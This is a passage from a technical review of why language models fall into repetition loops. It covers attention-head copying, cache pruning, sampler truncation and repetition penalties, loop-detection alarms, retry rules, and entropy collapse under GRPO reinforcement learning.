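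Probability rose from cycle to cycle in both natural and planted loops, as Xu, Liu and colleagues had also found. But the natural loops had high probability and low entropy from the start, while the planted ones began with much more uncertainty, which fell quickly around the second cycle. The text of a natural loop can therefore be close to certain before earlier copies have had much effect on it.

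### Heads that copy

Transformers use their context through attention heads. At each step, a head scores every earlier position against the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes on information from each position in proportion to its weight. An induction head gives high weights to tokens that came straight after an earlier occurrence of the current token, making them more probable as the next token. In "a b c d e c d e c d e", the final "e" matches two earlier ones, both followed by "c", so the head makes "c" more probable. Such copying is useful in ordinary text, for example when a name has to be spelled the same way again.

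An invented calculation shows how this could produce the rise and the ceiling that Xu, Liu and colleagues measured. Suppose a loop with a unit of 20 tokens follows 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, and a head gives each matching token 100 times the weight of any other token. After $m$ copies there are $m$ matches and $1000 + 19m$ other tokens, so the matches receive this share of the head's attention:

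$$\frac{100m}{1000 + 119m}$$

| Copies in the context | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on matching tokens | 9% | 31% | 59% | 78% | 84% |

Real models have hundreds of heads, and some favour other continuations. To see which heads supported a loop, Mahaut and Franzon translated each head's output into token predictions and compared the loop's next token with the most likely alternative. Two heads in Pythia-1.4B supported both natural and planted loops. In the natural loops, their support jumped at the second cycle, when the context first held enough repetition to copy from. Most of the other heads also supported the natural loops to some extent, so copying is probably only part of the explanation. This evidence is correlational because Mahaut and Franzon did not switch any heads off.

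*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a stronger test by Crosbie and Shutova, who disabled attention heads and found that induction heads are essential for learning a pattern from examples in the prompt. This is causal evidence about pattern copying, but it applies to loops only if a loop is uncontrolled pattern copying, as the survey assumes. The survey also describes a theory called "induction head toxicity", in which these heads come to dominate the model's output, suppress the other heads and make the entropy collapse.

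Attention heads pass their results to layers of neurons, some of which become more active when text repeats. It is unclear how closely these neurons depend on induction heads. The survey reports a causal analysis in which the neurons are often downstream of the induction heads and amplify their copying. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that the neurons and induction heads were concentrated in some of the same layers in Gemma-2B, but found no strong alignment in Pythia or LLaMA.

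*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) artificially activated internal features associated with repetition, and the output became more repetitive, most of all in GPT2-small. Lazaridis and colleagues have tried editing single neurons. Such experiments show that particular components can cause repetition, but not that they cause every loop.

### Inside a looping reasoning model

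Duan and colleagues looked for similar changes in reasoning models, mainly DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Entropy dropped abruptly towards zero when a loop began, in both numerical and statement loops. They also tracked a token that recurred in every cycle, such as the "But" at the start of a paragraph, and compared its hidden state (the list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer) from one cycle to the next. In later cycles the states were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1 and almost no distance between them.

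They also trained simple classifiers to distinguish looping from normal text using only the hidden states. The classifiers were between 99.1% and 99.8% accurate in this model and in Qwen3-8B.

All of this evidence is correlational, and much of it could be an effect of looping. A network that receives nearly the same recent text again should compute nearly the same states. High classification accuracy is also unsurprising, because anyone could tell normal reasoning from an established loop by reading the text.

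The period before the wording repeats is more informative. In Duan and colleagues' outputs, the internal states began to cycle while the sentences still differed in wording, so word-for-word copies can't have caused that first cycle. (The same shift in hidden states is the basis for their early-warning method.)

Words such as "But" and "Wait" were also unusually common just before a loop and drew an unusually large share of the model's attention. Duan and colleagues concluded that attention to these words drives the model into the loop. Their comparison of 50 looping and 50 non-looping outputs can't establish that, because a model already stuck would also write "Wait" more often.

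Duan and colleagues trace a loop's persistence to a "V-shaped" attention pattern, in which the model attends mostly to the first few tokens of the context and the most recent ones, in this case the last 128. This pattern is normal and usually harmless. But when a loop repeats a 20-token unit, about six copies of that unit fill those 128 positions, and attention to the repeated tokens then keeps rising. These measurements are consistent with repetition reinforcing itself, but Duan and colleagues did not alter the attention pattern to see whether the loop would stop.

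### Removing the copies from the cache

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changed what a looping model could attend to. While a model writes, the software caches "keys" and "values" for every past token. Attention heads use the keys to score a token and the values to read from it. In long outputs that had started to loop, some heads locked onto a narrow stretch at the end of the text.

Their mathematical argument explains why this can be stable. Many current models encode position in such a way that an attention score depends on the distance between two tokens and not on where they are in the text. If the text repeats every $P$ tokens, the current token and the earlier ones all have near-duplicates $P$ positions back, at the same distances from each other. The score $s_{t,i}$ that position $t$ gives to position $i$ therefore hardly changes from one cycle to the next:

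$$s_{t,i} \approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}$$

Once a model's internal states repeat, the attention head receives much the same input on each pass through the loop. This shows how a loop could persist, but the argument assumes that the states already repeat.

LoopGuard is a program that monitors the output for signs of a loop and deletes the repeated stretch from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a small sample of the distant context and a little recent text without the repeats. Xu, Wu and colleagues tested it under greedy decoding on prompts designed to cause loops. One set asked for structured data from long news articles, and the other asked the model to draft, correct and expand a text repeatedly. They call the prompts LoopBench, but these are unrelated to Duan and colleagues' tasks. The table gives the looping rates for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B.

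| What stays in the cache | Structured data | Repeated drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100%, 100% | 93.5%, 94.7% |
| The first tokens and a recent window | 100%, 100% | 97.2%, 98.4% |
| Tokens that have received the most attention | 100%, 100% | 99.8%, 100% |
| LoopGuard's selection | 1.3%, 1.7% | 2.7%, 2.3% |

The deleted copies remain in the output, but the model can no longer attend to them. This is good causal evidence that access to the recent copies sustains a loop. Pruning the cache continuously, without waiting for signs of a loop, still left 79.8% of runs looping, so a smaller cache isn't enough by itself to prevent loops. The method in the second row keeps roughly the two ends of the V and produced slightly more loops than the full cache on the drafting task. The third row suggests another feedback effect, in which repeated tokens attract attention, so the software keeps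 them.

The results are limited because both models are small and the drafting prompts explicitly call for a repeated procedure. A run counts as looping only if it nearly reaches the limit of 2,500 tokens, so a repetitive answer that stops early isn't counted. LoopGuard removes copies for all the heads at once, so the experiment can't show that induction heads in particular were responsible.

LoopGuard intervened 4.8 times per output on average. Deleting the copies got the model out of a loop, but signs of looping often came back, as one would expect if the intervention removes what sustains a loop but not its original cause.

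### What starts a loop and what sustains it

Pipis and colleagues separated the two in their graph task, where a walk can reset to the start at any point. They replaced 0.1% of the training examples with walks that only alternated between the start and the root. The retrained model behaved normally early in a walk, but once it began to loop, its probability of resetting rose towards 1 for most walks. In a model trained without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant or drifted down.

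A short calculation shows why so few examples are enough. In an ordinary walk, moving from the start to the root has probability 0.7 and resetting from the root has probability 0.3, so a full lap has probability 0.21. In a looping walk, it has probability 1. After $k$ resets, a learner that weighed the evidence perfectly would put this probability on being in a looping walk:

$$w_k = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.7 \times 0.21^k}$$

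Its probability of resetting again would be $w_k + 0.3(1 - w_k)$:

| Resets so far | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of another reset | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The looping examples are rare overall, but they make up nearly all the training walks with six resets in a row. Pipis and colleagues suggest that pretraining text could have the same effect, because it includes some passages that repeat many times.

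Because only the training data changed, the experiment shows a causal effect, at least for small models on this task. The feedback also worsened an existing loop. At temperature 0.2, the average number of returns from the root to the start rose from 6.16 to 33.52, and the share of walks that reached the goal fell from 19.83% to 9.95%.

The feedback had less effect where there was little looping to amplify. In the version of the task where the model keeps choosing the same wrong spoke, 0.1% looping examples were too few to produce the effect, but 1% were enough. With 1%, the average probability of the most visited spoke under greedy decoding rose from 0.209 on the first visit to the root to 0.797 on the tenth. At positive temperatures, the extra examples made little difference because sampling usually broke the repetition before confidence could build. When the ordinary training walks favoured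 untried spokes, adding looping examples caused no loops under greedy decoding.

Retraining experiments on language show the same separation. Xu, Liu and colleagues developed DITTO, which trains a model on repeated sentences to halve a token's probability with each copy. After this training, planted copies of a sentence made further copies less likely, and the share of duplicate sentences under greedy decoding fell from 14.5% to 2.85%. So weakening the feedback reduces repetition. But an older method, unlikelihood training, cut the share to between 0.05% and 7.4%, depending on the version, even though planted sentences still became more probable with each copy. So a model can keep the feedback and still rarely loop if it rarely starts to repeat itself.

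Stronger training could therefore remove learning errors that start loops while strengthening the feedback that sustains them. That feedback need not be an error, because text that has already repeated ten times often does continue to repeat, and a better predictor should predict that. Mahaut and Franzon's results give this some support. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, fell into repetition after 98.9% of natural prompts, compared with about 83% for the two larger ones, yet confidence rose more sharply in the larger models once the text repeated. Xu, Wu and colleagues, however, report that smaller models attend more strongly to repeated text and are less able to escape it.

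## When a loop can end: sampling rules, penalties and early detection

A model always leaves some probability for words that would end a loop, however strongly repetition reinforces itself. Those words can appear only if the sampler does not discard them. Chen and Wang calculate how likely a loop is to continue once it has started, setting aside how it starts.

### The chance of another copy

Suppose a loop has a unit of $L$ tokens and the context already holds $n$ copies. Let $s_{n,l}$ be the probability that the sampler picks the $l$-th token of the next copy, after any penalty or truncation. The chance of completing that copy is

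$$Q_n = \prod_{l=1}^{L} s_{n,l}$$

While the loop lasts, its text is known in advance, so each of these probabilities is a fixed number. Starting from $k$ copies, the chance of at least $m$ more is therefore a product too:

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies}) = Q_k\,Q_{k+1}\cdots Q_{k+m-1}$$

If each token of a 20-token loop has a probability of 0.9995, the probability $Q$ of repeating the whole loop once more is 0.99. If $Q$ stays at that level, the loop has a 37% chance of continuing for 100 more copies, since $0.99^{100} = 0.37$, but almost no chance of continuing for 1,000.

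The formula lets researchers study loops without waiting for them to happen. Chen and Wang repeated sentences and short structured passages up to 200 times, ran eleven instruction-tuned models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) over the text and computed what any given sampler would do at each position. With no truncation, the typical chance of leaving the loop after 200 copies was about 10% per copy for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.016% for Qwen3-8B. If those rates held for another 100 copies, the loop would continue through all of them 0.003% of the time in the Llama model and 98% in the Qwen model.

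### How truncation removes the exit

A model that samples from the full distribution always has some chance of leaving a loop, because the temperature formula gives every token a probability above zero. The loop may still never end, because that chance can shrink too quickly with each repetition.

Top-p sampling can make a loop impossible to escape. With a threshold of 0.9, the sampler can only choose the loop token at any position where that token has a probability of 0.9 or more, because the token meets the threshold alone. The loop is inescapable only if this happens at every position in the repeated unit.

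Other rules lock at different points. Greedy decoding locks as soon as the loop token is the most probable. Min-p sampling keeps only tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.1, it locks once the loop token is more than ten times as probable as the next most probable token.

Chen and Wang found that with top-p sampling at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the repeated passages, depending on the model, were fully locked through their last ten copies. It took 5 to 71 copies for half of the sentences to lock at every position.

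A low temperature makes locking easier if the sampler applies it before truncating. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With one rival token, a temperature of 0.7 raises the odds to the power 1/0.7, so odds of $9^{0.7} = 4.66$ to 1 are already enough. That is a probability of 0.823. (If several rivals share the remaining probability, the bar is lower still.)

Switching truncation off prevents only some loops. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured text, such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At a temperature of 0.6 with no truncation, 53 of 360 outputs from Qwen3-4B and 40 of 360 from Llama-3.1-8B still looped to the limit, compared with 59 and 54 under the developers' recommended settings. Without truncation a model always has some chance of leaving a loop, but a tiny chance makes little difference within 3,000 tokens.

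At a temperature of 1, the counts fell to 24 and 0, but the Llama model then produced only 47% of the items that the prompts requested, down from 66%. (The Qwen model's share rose from 34% to 40%.)

### Penalties that stop growing

A penalty can reopen the exit by making used tokens less probable. The simplest kind subtracts a number $d$ from a token's logit, which divides its odds by $e^d$ if no other token is penalised. If the loop token had probability $q$, it now has

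$$q' = \frac{q\,e^{-d}}{q\,e^{-d} + 1 - q}$$

Top-p at 0.9 still locks when $q'$ is at least 0.9, which means the original odds, $q/(1-q)$, were at least $9e^d$. A penalty of 1 therefore raises the locking threshold for $q$ from 0.9 to 0.961, a penalty of 2 raises it to 0.985, and a penalty of 3 to 0.9945. After 200 copies, the typical token in Chen and Wang's loops had a probability of at least 0.997 in every model, which is above all of these thresholds.

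A fixed penalty can thus fail however long the loop runs, but one that keeps growing eventually overcomes any fixed advantage. Chen and Wang prove that a growing penalty ends the loop under top-p sampling if it grows without limit at some position in the loop and if tokens that have not yet appeared keep some minimum share of the probability. The proof needs the second condition because the penalty may also apply to competing tokens that have already appeared.

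The table sorts the common penalties by this test. DRY and the count term, in the last two rows, penalise repeated sequences instead of single repeated tokens. The last column gives the share of passages still locked in their last ten copies, as a range across the eleven models.

| Penalty, with top-p 0.9 | How it grows during a loop | Still locked |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 71–100% |
| Presence (1.0): fixed amount for any used token | Doesn't grow | 19–100% |
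| Frequency (0.5): fixed amount per use in the last 64 tokens | Stops when the window is full | 15–99% |
| Repetition (1.1): rescales the logit of any token used in the last 64 | Limited by the size of the logit | 7–99% |
| Frequency, counted over the whole text | In step with the number of copies | 0% |
| DRY | Exponentially, unless formatting interrupts the match | 0–2% |
| Count term | Exponentially with the number of copies | 0% |

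The window makes a large difference to the frequency penalty. The default in llama.cpp is 64 tokens, which can hold at most four uses of a token that occurs once in each 20-token copy. At 0.5 per use, the penalty never exceeds 2. (Every real program has some limit on how far back it counts, so what matters in practice is whether the cap is high enough for the loops that occur.)

The repetition penalty has a separate defect, which is that its effect depends on the zero point of the logits. It divides a used token's logit by a factor such as 1.3 if the logit is positive and multiplies it by that factor if it is negative. Hollows (2026) points out in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* that this zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. At a factor of 1.3, a token with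 a logit of 10 loses 2.3, but if every logit were 12 lower, the same token would have a logit of −2 and lose only 0.6. Hollows ran five models twice at this factor, once with all logits shifted up by 5 and once with them shifted down by 5, and between 58% and 96% of the greedy tokens differed.

The same setting can also ruin structured text. Hollows tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on JSON, a data format that has to repeat brackets, commas and quotation marks. On 200 real-world specifications, 97% of outputs were valid without a penalty, 95.5% at a factor of 1.1, and 23% at 1.3.

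Frequency penalties can still damage structured output, though Hollows classes them, along with presence penalties, as free of both problems because they subtract amounts that don't depend on the zero point. When Chen and Wang applied a frequency penalty of 0.1 over a 4,096-token window, valid JSON outputs fell from 12 to 7 of 45 on Qwen3-4B and from 6 to 2 of 45 on Llama-3.1-8B. These samples are small, but the penalty grows with each repeated bracket just as it does with each repeated word in a loop.

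Mathematical reasoning also repeats symbols and phrases for good reason. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested three penalties on a distilled 7B reasoning model solving MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy was 90.8% without a penalty, 89.8% with a presence penalty and 87.2% with a repetition penalty. It fell to 43.8% with a frequency penalty, which has the best theoretical guarantee of the three.

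A more selective penalty may avoid this trade-off. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, based on how compactly the LZ77 compression algorithm can encode the text. They report that it let open reasoning models use greedy decoding without looping or losing capability, while frequency and repetition penalties left loops in up to 4% of outputs or more.

### DRY and its blind spot

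DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is a sampler that Philipp Weidmann proposed in 2024 and that llama.cpp and several similar programs now include. It penalises a token only if that token would extend an exact repeat. When the last $n$ tokens match an earlier passage, the token that followed them there loses

$$0.8 \times 1.75^{\,n-2}$$

from its logit, under the default settings and for matches of two tokens or more. A three-token match costs 1.4, and a ten-token match costs 70, which all but rules the token out.

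In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's next token extended a sequence of at least four tokens that had already appeared. Across three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, DRY cut this from 12.4% of steps to 6.5%. Changing the logits equally often but without regard to matches left the rate at 12.1%, so the reduction comes from the matching. The measure includes short and harmless repeats, so it isn't a rate of endless loops.

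To protect formatting, DRY stops a match at any "sequence breaker" (by default a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk) and never penalises the breakers themselves. Chen and Wang found that this protection also limits the penalty on loops. If the longest stretch between breakers in a loop has $g$ tokens, no match can be longer than $g-1$, so the penalty can't exceed $0.8 \times 1.75^{\,g-3}$. The penalty on a loop of short lines therefore doesn't grow after the second copy.

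They tested this by inserting a colon after every few tokens of ordinary sentences and repeating the resulting text. The table covers only passages that lock under top-p 0.9 without DRY.

| Tokens between colons | Largest DRY penalty | Probability at which the sampler still locks | Passages that stayed locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.953 | 392 of 398 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.973 | 385 of 410 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 0.9985 | 249 of 407 |
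| 8 | 13.1 | 0.9999998 | 1 of 415 |

With semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY unlocked all 2,843 passages. The gap also appears in ordinary use. When six models wrote freely with DRY on, 199 loops survived, and none had more than seven tokens between breakers. Such loops are typical of JSON records, short list items and quoted dialogue.

Chen and Wang's repair counts copies instead of measuring the length of the match. For each candidate token, it counts how many times in the last 4,096 tokens that token followed the same 24 tokens that precede it now. If this count, $c$, is at least 2, the candidate loses $0.8 \times 3^{\,c-2}$. Breakers don't interrupt the count and can themselves be penalised.

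The count term grows quickly enough to matter within a short output. No position in Chen and Wang's measurements could have needed a penalty above 37.6. For a 20-token loop, the count term exceeds that once the context holds eight copies, whereas a frequency penalty of 0.1 might need 376 copies to reach it.

They then generated 1,800 structured outputs with each sampler, 360 from each of five models. They also tested two of the models on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The accuracy columns give the change in percentage points from the default sampler, first for Qwen3-4B and then for Llama-3.1-8B.

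| Sampler | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the limit | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 348 | 319 | | |
| DRY | 167 | 150 | −2.5, −5.1 | −14.2, −11.4 |
| DRY with the count term | 34 | 0 | −2.1, −5.1 | −13.6, −10.8 |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 | −0.6, −0.2 | +0.2, −1.0 |

Adding the count term to DRY cut the number of loops from 167 to 34, and all 34 ended before the limit. They ended after a median of five or six copies in the two models for which Chen and Wang report this figure.

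The accuracy loss of 2.5 to 14.2 points comes from DRY's original rule, which penalises matches of only a few tokens. Derivations constantly reuse expressions, so the rule also penalises legitimate repetition. In one case the Qwen model derived $(a+5)(b+2)$ but gave its final answer as $(a+5)(a+2)$. DRY can also keep a model from finishing. Of the 85 MATH-500 problems that the Qwen model solved only without DRY, it hit the token limit on 58 when DRY was on.

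Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss. Llama-3-70B scored 92.1% on GSM8K without DRY and 92.0% with it. Their model was much larger, the problems were easy for it, and they let DRY look back over only 1,024 tokens. When Chen and Wang used the same range on MATH-500, the Qwen model's loss shrank to 9.2 points and the Llama model's hardly changed. The range therefore explains only a small part of the difference, and DRY looks unsafe as a default for small reasoning models.

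The count term alone avoids nearly all of that loss, but it still interferes with copying that a user requests. On 160 attempts at such tasks, Qwen3-4B succeeded 126 times with the default sampler, 29 times with DRY and 76 times with the count term alone. In a related test that required the same fixed note in each record, the models under DRY added extra spaces to later copies, which avoided an exact match but made the output wrong.

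None of these penalties catches semantic loops, because a change of wording resets the match. When Chen and Wang added the count term to DRY, the share of Qwen3-4B's outputs that had no verbatim loop but consisted mostly of near-duplicate lines rose from 8.9% to 12.2%. The combined share of both kinds of repetitive output still fell from 21.1% to 14.4%, so only some of the verbatim loops had turned into paraphrased ones.

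### Raising an alarm

Penalties act on every answer, most of which would never have looped, while a monitor can leave the sampler alone until it detects signs of a loop. It may be able to warn of a loop before any text repeats, since Duan and colleagues found that a model's internal states begin to cycle before its wording does.

Their alarm uses CUSUM (cumulative sum), a standard method for detecting a lasting change in a noisy signal. For each sentence $i$, a linear classifier turns the model's average hidden state into a score $x_i$, which is higher when the state resembles those seen in loops. The method then updates a running total:

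$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here $r$ is the average score in normal reasoning. Ordinary sentences lower the total, but never below zero, so a long healthy stretch can't hide a later change. A run of high scores raises it. Suppose six sentences score −0.5, 0.2, −0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 relative to $r$. The total goes 0, 0.2, 0, 0.8, 1.7, 2.8. If the alarm requires a total above 1.5 for two sentences in a row, it goes off at the sixth.

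Duan and colleagues tested this alarm on eight reasoning models. It caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead, but it also went off in 24% to 34% of normal outputs. Without the requirement that the total stay high for several sentences, it caught 72% to 86% of loops but raised false alarms in 40% to 62% of normal outputs.

Those rates come from test sets in which about half the outputs looped. If only 5% of 1,000 answers looped, an alarm that catches 74% of loops early and misfires on 24% of normal answers (the figures for the distilled Qwen 7B model) would give 37 correct early warnings and 228 false alarms. The alarm also isn't designed for numerical loops, which were the more common kind in most of the models on LoopBench.

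De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, criticise Duan and colleagues for tuning their threshold to detect loops while counting only early alarms as successes. They set their own thresholds so that at most 5% of healthy answers in a separate validation set raised an alarm. Their linear classifiers, trained to react from 256 tokens before a loop, warned ahead of most loops in Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, typically by 137 to 232 tokens. In Mistral-7B, the first alarm usually came after the loop had started. These results show that early warning is possible in some models, but with much less notice than Duan and colleagues' figures suggest. However, the three models were instruction-tuned models, not reasoning models.

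De Negri and colleagues also show that the usual classifier scores can be misleading. Every loop in their data ran to the token limit, so a rule based only on the length of the finished answer separated looping from healthy answers almost perfectly, yet it could never give a warning. None of six simple rules based on length, repeated text or the model's confidence gave warnings much more often than alarms at random moments did. This is hardly surprising for the text-based rules, since they depend on repetition that hasn't happened yet.

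A monitor based on token confidence can miss a loop that is already under way. One such monitor adds up $\log p(w_t) + H_t$, where $p(w_t)$ is the probability of the chosen token and $H_t$ is the entropy at that step. The sum averages zero when the model samples from its own distribution, so a large drift would suggest a problem. But in a confident loop the probability is close to 1 and the entropy is close to zero, so both terms are near zero and the sum barely changes. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) tested this monitor on simulated token streams in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*. It flagged 42% of the confident loops and 63% of the healthy streams.

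### Cutting the loop out and trying again

Detecting a loop early is useful only if the model can then do something better. WordSaladChopper, a program by Xie and colleagues, applies a linear classifier to the model's hidden state at each paragraph break. They trained the classifier on 1,000 reasoning traces, using a separate language model to mark paragraphs that were nearly identical to earlier ones. When the classifier flags two substantial paragraphs in a row as repetitive, or five very short ones, the program cuts the text there, adds the sentence "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem" and lets the model continue for a limited number of tokens, usually about 4,000.

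The main benefit is shorter output. On GPQA-Diamond with greedy decoding, the average answer from the distilled Qwen 1.5B model shrank from 23,449 tokens to 10,004, while accuracy fell from 32.8% to 31.8%. The 7B model's answers shrank by 54% and its accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. At a temperature of 0.6, where loops are rarer, the 7B model's answers shrank by only 14% and its accuracy didn't change. The classifier adds at most 0.4% to the running time.

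On GSM8K, cutting without a second attempt lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 89.8% to 78.2%, so many of the interrupted answers would have ended correctly. A second attempt brought accuracy back to 89.7%, though some answers fall into another loop after the cut. Each model also needs its own classifier, which runs only at paragraph breaks and so can't catch a loop that contains none, such as an endless string of digits.

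Going back further doesn't reliably help. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that combines signs of repetition and uncertainty in a CUSUM-like running total. When the total triggers an alarm, the program returns to an earlier point in the answer and continues with a mild repetition penalty and a block on the suspect phrases. On a distilled 1.5B model with weights stored at low precision, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.7% to 56.4% and used 5% more tokens, but accuracy on the harder Omni-MATH stayed at about 16.6%. In a smaller comparison, accuracy was 55.2% with no intervention, 54.0% when the program went back without changing the sampler, and 52.2% when it went back and added only the repetition penalty.

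A simpler option is to discard the answer and sample a new one. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, Jha (2026) tried this on a 122-billion-parameter reasoning model made of many small sub-networks, or experts, only a few of which run for each token. With three quarters of the experts removed, the model looped until it reached the output limit on 44 of 120 programming problems, while the full model at the same numerical precision looped on none.

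A presence penalty of 1.5 over a window of 20,480 tokens cut loops from 44 to 25 and raised solved problems from 71 to 86. This fits Chen and Wang's analysis, in which bounded penalties can break some loops but not all. The long window mattered because many of the repeated blocks were longer than the usual 64-token window.

Jha then added a rule that checks only the text. It stops an answer once the text ends in about six consecutive copies of the same block, which can be up to 6,000 characters long. The program then retries with a new random seed, up to three attempts in total. On saved answers, the rule would have stopped 72 of the 74 that had run to the limit and only 2 of the 360 that passed. On 130 problems not used to choose the rule, the pruned model with the presence penalty solved 89 at the first attempt and 104 within three attempts.

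Jha's rule does not detect loops early. On the saved answers, it stopped a loop after a median of 6,003 tokens, all of which are lost. It catches semantic loops only when they reach the token limit, which also triggers a new attempt. But the rule needs no access to the model's internal states and almost never interrupts a good answer. The new attempt also starts without the repeated text that would lead the model to loop again.

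Retrying helps most when looping happens by chance. The 130 problems took 175 attempts, about what we would expect if every attempt had a 27% chance of failing to finish. At that rate, about three problems should have failed to finish three times in a row, but nine were still looping after the third attempt. This suggests that some problems make this model loop on almost any attempt.

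## What reinforcement learning does to repetition and length

Unlike samplers, alarms and retries, reinforcement learning changes the model's own probabilities, so it could make loops either more or less likely. Models trained only by distillation already loop heavily, so reinforcement learning isn't a necessary cause. Some models loop much less after reinforcement learning than before it. Its side effects on the variety and length of a model's outputs are better documented.

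### How GRPO works

Much of the open research uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a close variant of it. One round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight.
2. An automatic check gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the answer's "advantage".
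4. An update raises the probability of every token in the answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others.

For answer $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all eight right in about two-thirds of rounds.

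Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a model writes the same paragraph five times and then reaches the right result, the update makes the repeats more likely along with the step that solved the problem. A loop that runs to the output limit normally has no final answer, so it counts as wrong and the update makes it less likely.

The training program often updates the model several times from one batch of answers. To limit how far the model drifts during these updates, the program stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by a set fraction, usually 20%. This "clipping" lets a token with a probability of 0.5 rise to about 0.6, but a token at 0.01 can reach only about 0.012 before the next batch.

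### Entropy collapse

Rewarding a token that is already likely narrows the model's choices, while rewarding an unlikely one widens them. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.72 bits. Raising the likelier token's probability to 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits, and raising the rarer token's to 0.3 instead increases it to 0.88 bits.

Models tend to be right more often when they are confident, so most of the reward goes to tokens that were already likely, and entropy falls. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as a covariance:

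$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\; \pi(a)\,A(a)\big)$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of choosing $a$, $A(a)$ is its advantage and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The derivation assumes a simplified model with a separate parameter for every choice, but the covariance also tracked the fall in entropy during the training of Qwen2.5-7B. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger for easy problems than for hard ones.

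Entropy falls steeply early in training. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models (pretrained only) on mathematics and programming, using no method to keep entropy from falling. The models came from four families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Over 2,400 updates, the first 200 accounted for 73% of the lost entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. By update 800, those figures were 94% and 93%. Agents show the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, by which point it had stopped exploring.

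Cui and colleagues found that one formula fitted the relationship between accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ in all of their runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Entropy is in natural units here, so $e^H$ is the effective number of choices per token, which is 1 when the model is certain. Accuracy therefore rises linearly as this number falls towards 1. Entropy can't fall below zero, so accuracy has a ceiling of $b - a$.

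With invented values of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, a model that starts at an entropy of 0.5 has an accuracy of 37%. When its entropy has fallen to 0.05, its accuracy is 49%. The ceiling is 50%, so further training could add only about one more percentage point.

Cui and colleagues tested each model on held-out problems after every four rounds of sampling and fitted $a$ and $b$ to the results. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to only the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The curve for Qwen2.5-7B was the same under three training algorithms, which suggests that the coefficients depend on the model and its training data.

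### A narrow model is not a looping model

Entropy collapse is easy to confuse with the drop in entropy inside a loop, but they are measurements of different things. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) distinguishes the entropy at a single token from policy entropy, which is an average over whole answers to many prompts. ("Policy" is the usual word in reinforcement learning for the model being trained.)

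A loop drives the entropy of its own tokens towards zero, but it hardly affects the policy's average entropy. If healthy answers average 0.3 and 5% of answers turn into loops with zero entropy, the overall average is still 0.285. Conversely, a model whose average entropy has fallen to 0.03 may write short, correct and nearly identical answers that never loop.

Low policy entropy could still increase looping, because sampling from a very confident model resembles greedy decoding, under which reasoning models loop most. But reinforcement learning also changes which token is most likely. In Pipis and colleagues' graph task, for example, rewarding walks that reach the goal could make the right step more likely than the reset, which would both lower the entropy and end the loop. The experiments on entropy collapse tracked accuracy and entropy but not looping, so they don't show which effect is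 stronger.

### Whether the ceiling is fixed

In a typical run, accuracy quickly rises and entropy quickly falls, then both level off, so a smooth curve could link the two even if neither caused the other. A better test is to keep entropy high and see whether accuracy ends up lower.

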